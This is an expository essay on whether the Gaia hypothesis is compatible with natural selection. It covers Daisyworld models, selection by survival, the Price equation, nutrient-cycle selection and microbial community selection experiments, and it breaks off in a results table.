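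They could do this because growth falls off on both sides of 22.5 °C. If the planet is too warm, black daisies cool it, which helps them grow, so they spread and cool it further. Once the temperature drops below 22.5 °C, each additional daisy slows the growth of the rest, and the spread stops. The same would happen in reverse if the daisies warmed the planet. Regulation of this kind requires only that life affects the temperature and grows best somewhere in the middle of a range, which is true of real organisms, so it does not depend on a lucky match between two colours.

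But the peaked curve is a weaker regulator than the two reins. It keeps the planet colder than suits the daisies best, and in general it would let life push its surroundings towards the limit of what life can tolerate. It also works only if the daisies respond before the temperature has changed too much.

The balance between the colours also depends on how much their preferred temperatures differ. In the standard model, black patches are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones. If black daisies also preferred temperatures 10 degrees higher, both colours would grow equally well at any planetary temperature, and the mixture would no longer respond to the sun. If the difference in preference is smaller, warming favours white daisies, which cool the planet, so the feedback is negative. If it is larger, warming favours black daisies, which warm the planet further.

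Boyle's example of harmful selection is a white daisy that prefers colder conditions than the black one. The white daisy would cool the planet, benefit from the cold and so cool it more. In the standard equations, this happens only if their preferred temperatures are more than 10 degrees apart. A smaller difference would weaken the regulation without reversing it.

In 1991 Ralph Keeling made regulation fail in Daisyworld by adding a black plant called kudzu, which grew best at 33 °C, 10.5 degrees above the white daisies' preferred temperature. Kudzu drove out the black daisies and heated the planet until the white daisies died too. Alone, it could barely regulate the temperature, and eventually all life died. Every organism in this model followed the ordinary rules of competition, so those rules do not guarantee regulation. The outcome depends on how each organism's preferred temperature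 relates to its effect on the planet's temperature, and the modeller chooses both.

### Cheats

Dawkins predicted that cheats, daisies that spent no energy on pigment, would ruin Daisyworld. Lovelock tested this by adding grey daisies, which matched the soil and grew 5 per cent faster than the others at any given temperature.

The equations show that such cheats do spread. While black and white daisies are in balance, grey soil is at exactly 22.5 °C, because 32.5 − 20*A* + 20(*A* − 0.5) equals 22.5 whatever the value of *A*. Grey daisies are therefore at the best possible temperature and also have their growth advantage. But as they replace white daisies under a bright sun, the planet warms, and white daisies regain their advantage because their colour keeps them cool. At *L* = 1.2 the black daisies disappear and the grey and white ones settle at a planetary temperature of about 24.5 °C,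 compared with 20.1 °C without cheats and 40.9 °C without life.

Lenton and Lovelock found that cheats left the range of habitable brightness unchanged, at 0.68 to 1.50, and slightly increased the total amount of life. They concluded that regulation can emerge only from traits that give the individuals carrying them a net benefit.

This answers Dawkins's prediction about daisies but not his general argument. In the earlier calculation, free riders and contributors shared a single climate. A white daisy, however, has a cooler patch than its grey neighbour, so it benefits individually from its pigment. Wood and colleagues report that the balance between colours fails if heat spreads so well that every patch has the same temperature. It also failed in Hywel Williams's work when chance rather than growth determined which colour took over bare ground.

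Organisms that produce a gas that spreads around the whole planet get no such local climate of their own, so rein control through daisy-like competition cannot explain how they would regulate it. The peaked growth curve might, since it does not depend on local differences. Watson and Lovelock suggested that if life removes carbon dioxide from the air, a colder Earth would have less active life, which would remove less of it. The gas would then build up and warm the planet again. The organisms would not need to benefit from regulating the climate, but the loop would work only while the planet was colder than the temperature at which life as a whole grows best.

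### Evolving preferences and colours

In the original model, the daisies never evolve. Dave Robertson and Jennifer Robinson changed this in 1998 by letting the temperature at which each kind grows best move towards the temperature of its patch. Even slow adaptation weakened the regulation, and fast adaptation destroyed it. As the sun brightened, black daisies adapted to the heat instead of giving way to white ones.

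The 10-degree rule explains why this is so damaging. Black and white patches settle at 27.5 and 17.5 °C, so daisies perfectly adapted to them would prefer temperatures exactly 10 degrees apart. A change in temperature would then no longer favour either colour.

Lenton and Lovelock replied that the modified model allowed life to flourish near absolute zero. Chemistry limits the temperatures at which life can grow, so they made daisies grow more slowly the further their preferred temperature was from an ideal one. Regulation returned, and in *Daisyworld revisited* they reported that life with limited adaptation survived from *L* = 0.51 to 2.32. Some of this gain came from hardier daisies rather than a steadier climate.

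Wood and colleagues add that organisms able to adapt to anything would not need a regulated planet. That is a fair defence of the limits, but Boyle points out that relying on them entirely would leave nothing for Gaia to explain. If physical limits on growth always stopped life before it made a planet uninhabitable, life could never drive itself extinct.

The evolution of colour has the opposite effect from the evolution of preferences. Lenton and Lovelock started with only grey daisies and let their albedo mutate in steps of 0.05, within the range set by the original black and white daisies. Paler daisies replaced darker ones as the sun brightened, and life again lasted until *L* = 1.50. When daisies could evolve to reflect all sunlight, life lasted until *L* = 3.2, when a bare planet would have been at 130 °C.

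Regulation now depended on the right mutation appearing in time. When the team cut the chance of mutation to a tenth, in two runs out of ten no new colour became common. Life in those runs ended at about *L* = 1.1, as it did for daisies that could not change their climate.

The hardest test is to let both traits evolve, and Wood and colleagues describe two models that did so. In the model by Williams and Jason Noble, the outcome depended on which trait mutated faster. Regulation failed if colour changed much more slowly than preference, but worked when colour mutated faster. At still higher rates, the daisies held the planet near one temperature until the sun became too strong and their population collapsed. New daisies then began to regulate the planet around a higher temperature.

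The other model, published by Wood and several of the same colleagues in 2006, spread the daisies over a grid and limited how far they could adapt. Temperature and population rose and fell together over hundreds of generations. In crowded conditions, dark daisies that grew best in heat outcompeted their neighbours while making the planet worse for all the daisies, and the population then crashed. Areas that happened to be free of these cheats survived best and spread, until new cheats appeared. Life persisted, but the planet was far less steady than the original Daisyworld.

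### The work that critics overlooked

Arthur and Wilkinson complain that Doolittle's book ignores almost all of this and treats the debate as if it had stopped in 1982, although modellers have since spent decades answering the evolutionary critics. They cite about ten studies of evolving Daisyworlds and of very different models. One is the Flask model, in which simulated microbes come to recycle nutrients under simple rules of reproduction and mutation. In their view, this work shows that Gaia is compatible with natural selection and that regulation need not be built into the models from the start.

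Their complaint is fair regarding the 1983 model. Two types of daisy that don't evolve are a poor basis for judging the whole field, and later models show that regulation can survive cheats, mutation and a good deal of adaptation. But being compatible with natural selection is a modest result, since Keeling's lethal kudzu is too.

Some of the alternatives share the feature that Doolittle objects to. In Guild, one of the models on Arthur and Wilkinson's list, Keith Downing and Peter Zvirinsky simulated bacteria that recycle nutrients. Wood and colleagues point out that the bacteria's selfish adaptations always helped regulation there, as in Daisyworld, and that all the bacteria preferred the same ratio of nutrients. When those preferences could evolve, they moved towards the existing conditions and regulation got worse.

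Downing later built a model with more realistic chemistry, in which everything organisms did used energy from a limited supply. A strong tendency towards global regulation appeared in only 20 of 100 cases. Wood and colleagues caution that the model had no energy source as plentiful as sunlight is on the Earth, so we cannot use this figure to estimate how often real biospheres would regulate themselves. The result does show that regulation can arise, though it often does not, when the modeller has not arranged for every selfish adaptation to support it.

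Gaia's defenders have conceded much of this. Lenton, Daines and colleagues, in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, call Daisyworld a special case, because the traits that help an individual daisy also regulate the planet. They accept that Daisyworld shows how regulation could persist but not why a biosphere with these properties would arise. If only some biospheres happen to have these properties, those may be the ones that last. This possibility led Doolittle to change his mind about Gaia.

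## Whether survival alone can count as selection

The idea that selection can act on things that never reproduce is older than its use in defence of Gaia. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, takes an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz, with some mica. When it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn into clay, but the quartz hardly changes, and rivers carry it to the sea, where it forms most beaches. The grains on the beach are on average more durable than those in the original rock, even though no grain of quartz has offspring.

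Arthur and Wilkinson use the term "selection by survival" for cases where the make-up of a set of non-reproducing things changes because some last longer than others. Lewontin's recipe seems to exclude such cases because it requires inheritance, and things like grains of sand inherit nothing. Doolittle suggests extending the recipe so that lasting counts as well as reproducing. A thing's resemblance to its earlier self would then replace the resemblance between offspring and parents.

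The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard applied the idea to living things in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), where he proposed that biologists could assess fitness by how long lineages last. One of his examples is the quaking aspen, whose underground runners send up what look like separate trees. The trunks share a root system that passes nutrients between them. Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, covers more than 40 hectares and has survived for tens of thousands of years. Bouchard considers it a single organism that has succeeded by growing and lasting, and that adapts as changes slowly accumulate among its parts.

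Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, objects that the aspen does reproduce, on a smaller scale. New trunks grow from old ones, can differ from them and can pass the differences on, so selection among the trunks follows Lewontin's recipe. A grove can therefore adapt without having offspring, but only because its parts reproduce, and the same could be true of a biosphere.

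### A thousand biospheres

Doolittle applied selection by survival to Gaia in 2014. To see how it works, imagine 1,000 biospheres on separate planets. Half of them regulate their climate and have a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each period. The other half do not, and have a 5 per cent chance. After *n* periods, the numbers left are on average:

regulated = 500 × 0.99ⁿ

unregulated = 500 × 0.95ⁿ

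| Periods | Regulated | Unregulated | Share regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 50 | 302 | 38 | 89% |
| 100 | 183 | 3 | 98% |
| 200 | 67 | 0 | almost 100% |

This explains why most of the survivors are regulated, without appealing to offspring or competition for space. Regulation helps to explain why 302 regulated biospheres were left after 50 periods, but all of them were regulated at the start, so their survival does not explain how they became regulated.

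Arthur and Wilkinson describe selection by survival as "(almost) a tautological observation" that things that survive have properties that enable them to survive. They make an exception for cases in which the survivors also change, as they do in Doolittle's model. In that model, a biosphere may acquire a trait that delays its extinction, much as an organism may acquire a useful mutation. The extra time makes a second such trait more likely to appear before the biosphere dies out.

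The effect can be large. Suppose all 1,000 biospheres start out unregulated, and each survivor has a 1 per cent chance per period of acquiring a trait that cuts its risk of extinction from 5 to 1 per cent. About 160 will acquire it before they die out. If they can then acquire a second protective trait at the same rate, about 79 of the 160 will do so before dying out. If the first trait gave no protection, only about 25 would. Survivors can therefore have combinations of traits that none of them had at the start.

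### The shrinking population

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Papale explains that, for Godfrey-Smith, such selection can explain how common a trait is but can hardly explain how new traits arise, because things that never multiply provide no extra individuals in which the next improvement could occur.

In the example, there are never more than 160 biospheres with the first trait, and 79 of them acquire the second. If the 160 could reproduce until they filled the 1,000 original places, about 500 biospheres would acquire the second trait.

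Bourrat simulated the extreme case with 5,000 individuals that could neither reproduce nor change. The program gave each one a fixed chance of surviving a period, picked at random between 0 and 99 per cent. The population soon died out. With these settings, only about 60 individuals would be left on average after 50 periods. Their average chance of surviving another period would be 97 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original population. Selection is very effective here, but it soon ends because the individuals that die are not replaced.

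Bourrat accepts that complex adaptations are nearly impossible in a population whose members survive but do not reproduce, even if they can mutate, unless the population is enormous or very lucky. He denies that this makes selection by survival a different kind of process from selection involving reproduction. In his view, reproduction and heredity could have begun as lucky changes among things that merely survived. Papale points out that, on this account, reproduction must still appear before adaptations can build up.

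The philosopher Samir Okasha was once as dismissive as Godfrey-Smith. In 2006 he remarked that atoms differ in their chances of decaying and buildings in their chances of being demolished, so both undergo selection in this weak sense. He added that the idea becomes interesting only when things reproduce. Doolittle answered that an atom does not become more durable as it ages, and a building does so only if people improve it. A community of organisms, however, changes by itself because its members reproduce and evolve, so the communities that have lasted longest may have become better at lasting.

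On this reply, selection among biospheres need not produce new traits, because evolution inside each biosphere can. But selection among biospheres then contributes much less than selection contributes to the evolution of an eye. Each part of the regulation would have to arise as an accidental by-product of competition among microbes, and selection among biospheres would only remove the planets where this did not happen.

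### Growth in place of reproduction

In *A Chemostat Model for Evolution by Persistence*, Neto and Doolittle (2022) address the shrinking population with a thought experiment about a chemostat, a vessel in which biologists keep bacteria growing at a constant density. Nutrients flow in and the outflow carries cells away, keeping the total at about a billion cells. They call each cell and all its descendants a subclone. A subclone cannot have offspring, because any descendants of its cells belong to the same subclone, so it can only grow, shrink or disappear.

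All but one of the subclones present at any moment will eventually disappear. The remaining one will then fill the vessel with a billion cells, each the founder of its own subclone. The subclones never reproduce, but the reproduction of their cells keeps supplying new competitors. Doolittle had already argued that growth of this kind can replace reproduction in building complex adaptations.

A subclone can also have useful traits that no single cell has, such as variety. A mutation that makes cells differ in the temperature they prefer is a handicap while the vessel stays at one temperature, because many of the cells grow poorly. But if the temperature changes, the varied subclone is more likely to contain cells that can cope.

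In nature, the counterpart of a subclone is a clade, such as the mammals, which consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. Clades seem to undergo selection by survival. Neto and Doolittle cite a 2020 study by Knope and colleagues of about 30,000 living and 20,000 fossil genera of marine animals. It found that clades whose members had more varied ways of life were better protected from extinction, especially during mass extinctions.

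Doolittle uses clades to answer Dawkins's demand for rival biospheres. All known life descends from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), a single organism or species that lived at least 3.5 billion years ago. LUCA presumably had contemporaries whose descendants all died out. If so, the clade that now makes up the living part of Gaia once had rivals on this planet and outlasted them.

Hermida and Okasha reply that those rivals must have died out very early, whereas most of the traits that Gaia theorists want to explain appeared much later. A regulated climate is also hard to explain by selection among clades, because competing clades on the same planet share its air and oceans. If LUCA's descendants had steadied the climate, their rivals would have benefited too. Selection among microbes faces the same problem with global benefits. Selection among clades could still favour benefits that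 mostly stay within a clade. One of Doolittle's examples is the exchange of genes between species, which a shared genetic code makes easier. Separate planets would avoid the problem of shared benefits, since their climates are independent.

### When a by-product has a function

Hermida and Okasha show that a by-product of what helps individual organisms can sometimes also have a function for the biosphere, because a trait can arise as a by-product at one level and then undergo selection at a higher one. Critics of Gaia have often assumed that such by-products cannot have a function for the biosphere.

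They compare two ways in which one species can outlast another. Suppose grey squirrels find food better than red squirrels and drive them to extinction. The grey species survives only because individual grey squirrels did better than individual red ones. Selection among squirrels fully explains why being grey goes with survival, so greyness has no function for the species.

Suppose that in some species, selection favours animals that move away from their birthplace, perhaps because this prevents inbreeding. As a side effect, these species spread over a wider area, which makes them harder to wipe out. Avoiding inbreeding explains why the animals disperse, but not why widespread species last longer. If such species outlast others because they are widespread, a wide range has a function for the species, even though it began as a by-product.

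For Hermida and Okasha, the key factor is the covariance between a trait of the larger units and their survival or reproduction, meaning how closely the two go together. If selection among the smaller units explains the covariance, the larger units have only undergone sorting. If it does not, and the trait itself helps the larger units last, real selection is occurring at the higher level and the trait has a function there.

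The 1,000 biospheres could pass this test. Suppose the regulated ones have a steady climate because of a gas that microbes give off as waste. Competition among the microbes explains why they make the gas, but planets with the gas stay inhabited for longer because of its effect on the climate. Steadying the climate would then be a function of the gas for those biospheres, and selection among biospheres would explain why regulation remained common. The by-product reply to Doolittle and Dawkins is therefore compatible with the claim that regulation exists for the benefit of a biosphere, provided that there is a set of biospheres for selection to act on.

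### A population of one

Hermida and Okasha accept most of what Doolittle now says. They grant that selection requires neither reproduction nor competition, and that selection can turn a by-product into an adaptation by maintaining it. This is a notable concession from Okasha, given his earlier remark about buildings. But they insist that selection needs a population whose members differ, and they conclude that the traditional criticism of Gaia was "basically correct".

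Doolittle argued that his reasoning still works when there is only one biosphere. A single unregulated biosphere with the same chances as before of dying out or becoming regulated has only a 7 per cent chance of lasting 100 periods. If it does last that long, there is a 97 per cent chance that it has become regulated. The existence of other biospheres makes no difference to these figures.

The calculation is correct, but it shows only that long survival can be evidence of regulation. The biosphere became regulated through a lucky change and then lasted. There was no population of biospheres in which regulation could become more common as others died out. The strength of the evidence also depends on how easily regulation arises. If the protective trait arose a hundred times less often, the chance that a survivor had it would fall from 97 to 13 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for planets,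 and the inference is harder still because observers can exist only on a planet that has survived.

Hermida and Okasha add that with only one biosphere, it is very hard to distinguish selection from luck. In the example, 38 of the 500 unregulated biospheres lasted 50 periods by chance, so about 38 of the 302 regulated survivors would probably have lasted without their regulation. Comparing the two groups shows that most of the other regulated survivors lasted because of regulation. No such comparison is possible with a single biosphere. Hermida and Okasha liken it to a coin biased towards heads that lands heads on its only toss, which could be due to the bias or to chance.

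They may be too pessimistic about what a single history can show. If geologists could trace how a particular feedback countered a particular disturbance, that would be some evidence that regulation had helped the biosphere survive it, although it would not make the biosphere's survival a case of selection.

If there are other inhabited planets, selection by survival could explain why long-inhabited planets tend to be regulated. Hermida and Okasha point out that this would explain a general pattern among planets, whereas Lovelock wanted to know why the Earth in particular has stayed habitable.

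Arthur and Wilkinson think it doesn't matter whether biologists call such explanations Darwinian. But the disagreement over a population of one is about more than the label, because under selection by survival, the benefits of regulation can explain why it exists only when there are several biospheres.

### Selection among the parts

Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, tries to reconcile a single Gaia with natural selection by changing the level of description. He uses an equation that George Price published in 1970, which divides any change in the average value of a trait into two parts. Written so that it matches Lewontin's recipe, it says:

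Δ(average *Z*) = *H*² β Var(*Z*) + E(Δ*Z*)

*Z* is the trait, such as a planet's albedo, and Δ means the change from one time to another. The other terms are:

- Var(*Z*), the variance, which measures how much the members of the population differ in the trait.
- β, the slope that relates fitness to the trait. Fitness here means a member's growth divided by the average growth in the population.
- *H*², the heritability, which measures how closely later values of the trait follow earlier ones.
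- E(Δ*Z*), the transmission bias, which is the average change in the trait between parents and their offspring, or within members that simply survive.

The product of the first three is the part of the change due to selection, so if any of them is zero, there is no natural selection.

The equation applies to the 1,000 biospheres even though they have no offspring. Let *Z* be 1 for a regulated biosphere and 0 for an unregulated one. The variance is 0.25 at the start, β is 1.55 over 50 periods, and *H*² is 1 because no biosphere changes type. The selection term is 1 × 1.55 × 0.25, or 0.387, which equals the rise in the regulated share from 0.5 to 0.887. Bourrat says the calculation cannot settle whether the process is genuine natural selection. The equation is true of any such change by definition, and biologists have to decide how to interpret its terms.

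For a single Gaia the variance is zero, because one thing cannot differ from itself. The selection term disappears and leaves:

Δ*Z* (Gaia) = E(Δ*Z*)

All change in Gaia therefore appears as transmission bias, which here just means that one thing has changed over time. So far, the equation supports the critics.

But Gaia has parts, and Bourrat applies the same equation to them. He imagines a planet with four ecosystems of equal size. One has turned white (albedo 1) and the others are black (albedo 0), so the planet's albedo is 0.25. The white ecosystem then doubles in size at the expense of the black ones, which raises the planet's albedo to 0.5. At the level of the planet, this is a transmission bias of 0.25. Among the ecosystems, the variance is 0.1875, β is 1.33 and *H*² is 1. Their product is also 0.25, so selection among the ecosystems accounts for the whole change. Bourrat regards the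 two descriptions as equally correct.

He concludes that Gaia can have adaptations, in the sense that selection among its parts can produce its traits. This sense is weaker than the one in dispute, because Williams's Principle requires selection among wholes, and rewriting the equation does not provide any. The equation describes how a trait changes, whether or not the change helps anything to live, so the method would also apply to the microbes whose waste poisoned their surroundings. If selection made them more common, the resulting harm to the planet would count as a product of selection just as much as any benefit.

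Bourrat recognizes some of these limits. Selection in one ecosystem may cancel out selection in another, so the planet as a whole may not change. He also accepts that the equation cannot explain why free riders do not ruin the system. He explains this by the variety of the Earth's environments. To ruin the system, a free rider would have to invade every habitat before the first ones it exploited collapsed, which he considers very unlikely. Where the harm stays local, the damaged patches die out and healthier neighbours spread into their space.

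Bourrat acknowledges that this argument does not work for a gas that spreads around the world. For such cases, he turns to the idea that a single system might improve through repeated collapse and recovery. His argument about local harm is more promising because it relies on many smaller units within the biosphere that can replace one another.

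## Whether cycles and ecosystems can be selected inside the biosphere

Lenton suggests that selection could act on ecosystems and nutrient cycles, which are larger than organisms but smaller than the planet. Both exist in more than one version, so selection among them would avoid the problem that there is only one biosphere. However, neither reproduces as a microbe does, and it is hard to say where one cycle or ecosystem ends and another begins.

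### The song and the singers

In 2017 Doolittle argued that biologists should look for selection among nutrient cycles rather than among the microbes that run them. In his theory, which he calls "it's the song, not the singer", cycles last in a similar way to a folk song, which can outlast its singers because people who hear it learn it.

In the nitrogen cycle, nitrogen-fixing microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonium. Other microbes get energy by turning ammonium into nitrate. Denitrifiers use the nitrate much as animals use oxygen, and release nitrogen gas back into the air. Many unrelated species can carry out each step. If one species of denitrifier dies out, others can use the nitrate, and bacteria can acquire the genes for denitrification from other species.

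Doolittle says that the cycle "recruits" organisms. He means that a running cycle supports any organism that can perform one of its steps, so such organisms evolve and spread, and they keep the cycle running. He calls this renewal "re-production" because it regenerates the same cycle rather than creating a second one. If he is right, the genes for denitrification are common today partly because the nitrogen cycle has lasted.

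The history of these genes gives the theory mixed support. *The emergence of metabolisms through Earth history and implications for biospheric evolution* (2025), a reconstruction of when microbes acquired their chemical abilities, found that some genes for fixing nitrogen arose in separate lineages and came together through gene transfer. But methane production and oxygen-producing photosynthesis have mostly stayed in the lineages that perform them today for billions of years. One possible reason is that both need a lot of cellular machinery, which is hard to transfer.

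*Persistence of functional microbiota composition across generations* (2021) tested the theory on gut microbes and found that the mix of functions stayed similar from one generation of hosts to the next. But most of the data came from a single marker gene, and the team had to infer the microbes' functions from published genomes. They acknowledged that this could make the communities look more alike than they are.

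Even clear evidence that cycles recur would not show that selection acts on them. Chemistry allows only a limited number of ways to recycle nitrogen, so microbes might rebuild the same cycle because the same opportunities keep arising. The cycle could then outlast the species that take part in it without being selected.

### Replicators and interactors

Doolittle's theory relies on the philosopher David Hull's distinction between two roles in natural selection. A replicator passes on its structure, as a gene does when a cell copies it. An interactor interacts with its surroundings as a unit, and its success or failure affects which replicators are passed on. A rabbit is an interactor. If it escapes foxes and breeds, copies of its genes survive.

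Hull defined selection, in the words Doolittle quotes, as a process in which the "differential extinction and proliferation of interactors" causes some of the replicators that produced them to last better than others. This definition does not require interactors to reproduce, so a nutrient cycle could be an interactor, with the genes of its microbes as the replicators. Doolittle finds support in Okasha, who wrote that groups must reappear regularly for this kind of selection to have lasting effects, but that one group need not be the parent of the next.

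This removes the need for a cycle to have offspring, but it does not show that selection among cycles ever happens. Denitrifiers thrive where there is nitrate, and ordinary competition among microbes seems enough to explain that. Boyle raises the same worry about selection of large entities in general, and thinks calling a cycle an interactor may only redescribe the facts in terms of genes. To show that cycles are selected, a biologist would need at least two versions of a cycle, one of which lasts longer because of something the whole cycle does.

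### Telling one cycle from another

Even identifying two versions of a cycle is difficult, because nutrient cycles share steps and form a network. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, propose to distinguish versions by their effects on the climate. They define a distinct variant as one route for recycling a nutrient, together with the genes that drive it, provided that the route affects the climate in a way that changes how long the route lasts compared with others.

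The model has four species of microbe and one nutrient, which occurs in three chemical forms. Species A and B recycle the nutrient in two steps. Species C and D can together replace A, doing in two steps what A does in one, so the second route runs from C to D to B. Both routes need B, and it is impossible to tell without further information whether this is one cycle or two.

Each species contains some individuals that perform its reaction and some that do not. Their fitness, or average number of offspring, is:

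fitness of a performer = *W* (1 + *sJ*)

fitness of a non-performer = *W*

*W* is the baseline fitness, *J* is the amount of the nutrient in the form the species uses, and *s* is the benefit of using it. The reaction is purely a by-product if *s* is zero and a burden if *s* is negative. The team gave *s* the same value in all four species, so selection among individuals did not favour either route.

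The difference between the routes came from the climate. Together, A and B gave off by-products that reacted with a reservoir of some substance, much as warming might deplete a frozen store of greenhouse gas. The climate stayed the same until the by-products had used up the reservoir, then changed abruptly and suppressed species C, which the longer route needed.

The result depended on how slowly the climate changed compared with the microbes. When the climate changed 10 times more slowly, the by-products exhausted the reservoir, species C declined and the A–B route displaced its rival. When it changed 20 times more slowly, with all other settings the same, fewer by-products reacted in each generation of microbes, and both routes remained. The team concede that this difference is trivial as programming, but they use it to show that whether a cycle survives can depend on a property of the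 climate unrelated to why its microbes spread. They loosely compare this to mutation, where the chemical cause of a change in a gene is unrelated to whether the change is useful.

They suggest that something similar happened when oxygen built up in the air over two billion years ago. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen and respiration that uses it formed one pair, and the oxygen drove older, oxygen-free pairs from most of the planet's surface. The nitrogen cycle may have had rival versions too. In the early ocean, most usable nitrogen was probably ammonium in deep water. Microbes that processed this ammonium may have used more oxygen than the photosynthesis it fed could supply, which would have delayed the modern, nitrate-based version.

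A sceptic could say more simply that, in the model, A and B made a poison that killed C. Boyle and colleagues accept that existing theories of how organisms alter their surroundings could probably handle such a case. They reply that local interactions like this usually settle into a balance, whereas a global change in climate can be irreversible and so can permanently change which genes survive. Their strongest evidence is that the A–B route won only when the climatic settings allowed it, although selection among individuals was the same for both routes. By the test Hermida and Okasha proposed, this is a reasonable candidate for selection above the level of the organism.

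But this selection is between two variants, and ends when one wins. It also doesn't make the planet more habitable. In the simulations, the nutrient became scarcer after the A–B route won, because the planet had lost one way of recycling it. Recycling was greatest when the cycles had no effect on the climate.

Using a separate model, the team estimated a chance of about 1 in 20 that a partnership between microbes and their environment would arise, survive local competition, last long enough to affect the climate and then benefit from that effect. They expect this only in rare, major upheavals, not in the gradual building of complex adaptations. They also stress that local selection will often favour traits that eventually destabilize the climate, a problem that selection among cycles does not remove.

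### Microbes in a flask

Selection among ecosystems has a better chance of improving the environment, at least in simulations. *The Flask model* (Williams and Lenton, 2007) simulates microbes in a container with a steady supply of nutrients. Each microbe has genes, which can mutate, that determine which nutrients it takes in and gives off, how it affects conditions such as temperature or acidity, and in which conditions it grows best. Unlike the colour of a daisy in Daisyworld, a microbe's effect on its surroundings has no built-in connection with what helps it grow.

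Recycling emerged reliably in a single flask. The first microbes use some nutrients and leave others as waste. A mutant that can live on the waste has no competitors for it, so it spreads. Eventually every waste product is eaten by some microbe, and the flask can support far more life than it could on the incoming nutrients alone. Ordinary selection for finding food is enough to produce this recycling, as we would expect if the by-product reply to Doolittle and Dawkins is right.

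Sometimes a "rebel" microbe that could use a neglected nutrient multiplied so fast that it changed the flask's temperature or acidity before the others could adapt. The population then crashed, and occasionally all life died out. In one run that Lenton describes, recycling returned after such a crash with much the same set of feeding traits, although the environment had settled into a different state. He treats this as an example of organisms re-producing a cycle, in Doolittle's sense. But the modellers had fixed the chemistry in advance, so the cycle may have returned because few others were possible.

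Williams and Lenton then connected several simulated flasks so that some microbes could move between them. In *Environmental regulation in a network of simulated microbial ecosystems* (2008), they reported that the flasks tended to develop conditions close to the best ones for microbial growth. Competition within a flask could not explain this, because all the microbes in a flask share the same conditions.

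This happens because larger communities send out more migrants. Suppose one community improves its flask and grows to 1,000 microbes, while its neighbour spoils its flask and has only 200. If 1 per cent of each population moves to the other flask, the ten newcomers make up almost 5 per cent of the smaller community, while the two going the other way make up only 0.2 per cent of the larger one. The larger community therefore changes the smaller one much more than the reverse, and the trait of improving the environment spreads from flask to flask.

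This worked best when the flasks exchanged microbes at an intermediate rate. If mixing is too fast, no differences between flasks remain for selection to act on, and if it is too slow, a successful community can hardly spread. Life was also less likely to die out when there were more flasks. When the modellers suddenly disturbed the environment, the combined effect of the microbes, on average, opposed the disturbance.

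The same process can protect contributors from cheats. In a later version, microbes that completed a recycling loop grew more slowly than cheats that did not. Cheats had the advantage within a flask, but flasks full of cheats held few microbes, and denser recycling communities spread into them.

This selection operates only while poor conditions limit growth. Once conditions improve enough that nutrients limit growth instead, further improvement no longer makes a community denser. The environment can then drift until it becomes harmful and selection resumes. This would keep conditions tolerable rather than ideal, which fits Lovelock's later claim about Gaia better than his original one.

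### Too many parents

In the Flask model, the members of a community move to the next flask separately and mix with microbes from elsewhere, so the community does not copy itself. Godfrey-Smith thinks such mixing undermines the idea of inheritance, because "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all".

The philosopher Elliott Sober compared a community that has several parents to a child, who has two. Doolittle answers that two parents are few enough for a child to resemble them more than it resembles other people. A child's genes trace back to many ancestors only over many generations, but a new community may draw each of its species from a different source in one generation.

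A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each new community is an equal mixture of *k* communities picked at random, and that its traits are the average of theirs. Then:

variance among new communities = variance among old communities ÷ *k*

With two parents, half of the variance remains, but with 100, only 1 per cent does, so selection has almost nothing to act on. This calculation is too pessimistic for a trait that depends on a single species, since the species can arrive intact and multiply. It is more realistic for traits that depend on a particular combination of species, which mixing breaks up. This is a problem for the theory because these are the traits that most clearly belong to the community rather than to one of its members.

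Lenton replies that critics cannot simply assert that a community has too many parents for selection to work. He argues that selection depends on whether the community's properties are continuous enough over time, which researchers should settle with mathematics or measurements. In the connected flasks, communities kept enough of their properties for selection to work, even though their members moved one by one. Lenton and colleagues add that members of real microbial communities sometimes travel together, and that when two communities mix, the one that uses resources more efficiently may dominate.

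This is a good answer to the claim that selection among communities is impossible. But the simulation cannot show how much continuity there is in soil or seawater, because the modellers chose how often the microbes moved. Biologists can measure continuity as heritability, using the slope of the line relating the average trait of offspring to that of their parents. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (2026) explains why the slope tends to be lower for groups than for individuals. Cells divide many times between rounds of selection, and some species divide faster than others, so a community can change a good deal before it founds a new one.

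### Breeding whole communities

In 2000, William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias tested whether people could breed ecosystems as they breed animals. They grew thale cress in pots containing soil microbes, and used soil from the pots with the largest plants to start the next set of pots. In other lines, they used soil from the pots with the smallest plants. The two kinds of soil came to differ in how well plants grew in them.

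Swenson's team also compared small samples of soil with samples 100 times larger. They expected the small samples to vary more, which would give selection more differences to act on, but the results did not support this. They suspected a "butterfly effect", in which tiny initial differences grow unpredictably. *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* (2019) offers a simpler explanation, which is that a small sample differs from its parent largely by chance, and communities do not reliably pass on such differences.

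Later results have varied widely. Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, combined 13 experiments that compared selected communities with communities chosen at random. They measured the effect as:

effect = ln (average trait in selected lines ÷ average trait in control lines)

They reversed the sign when the experimenters were trying to lower the trait. Zero means that selection did no better than random choice, and 0.1 is an improvement of roughly 10 per cent. Eight of the experiments give an idea of the range:

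| Trait under selection | Communities per line | Selected lines | Parent communities mixed? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of cycloheximide, a fungicide | 92 | 1 | No | 2.20 |
| Breakdown of starch | 24 | 1 | No | 0.49 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 30 | 6 | Yes | 0.32 |
| Breakdown of chitin | 30 | 1 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Greener leaves in host plants | 20 | 3 | Yes | 0.02 |
| Breakdown of 3-chloroaniline, a pollutant | 15 | 4 | Yes | 0.002 |
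| Development time of host insects on a high-sugar diet | 3 | 10 | No | −0.003 |
| Higher microbial biomass | 30 | 1 | Yes | −0.05 |

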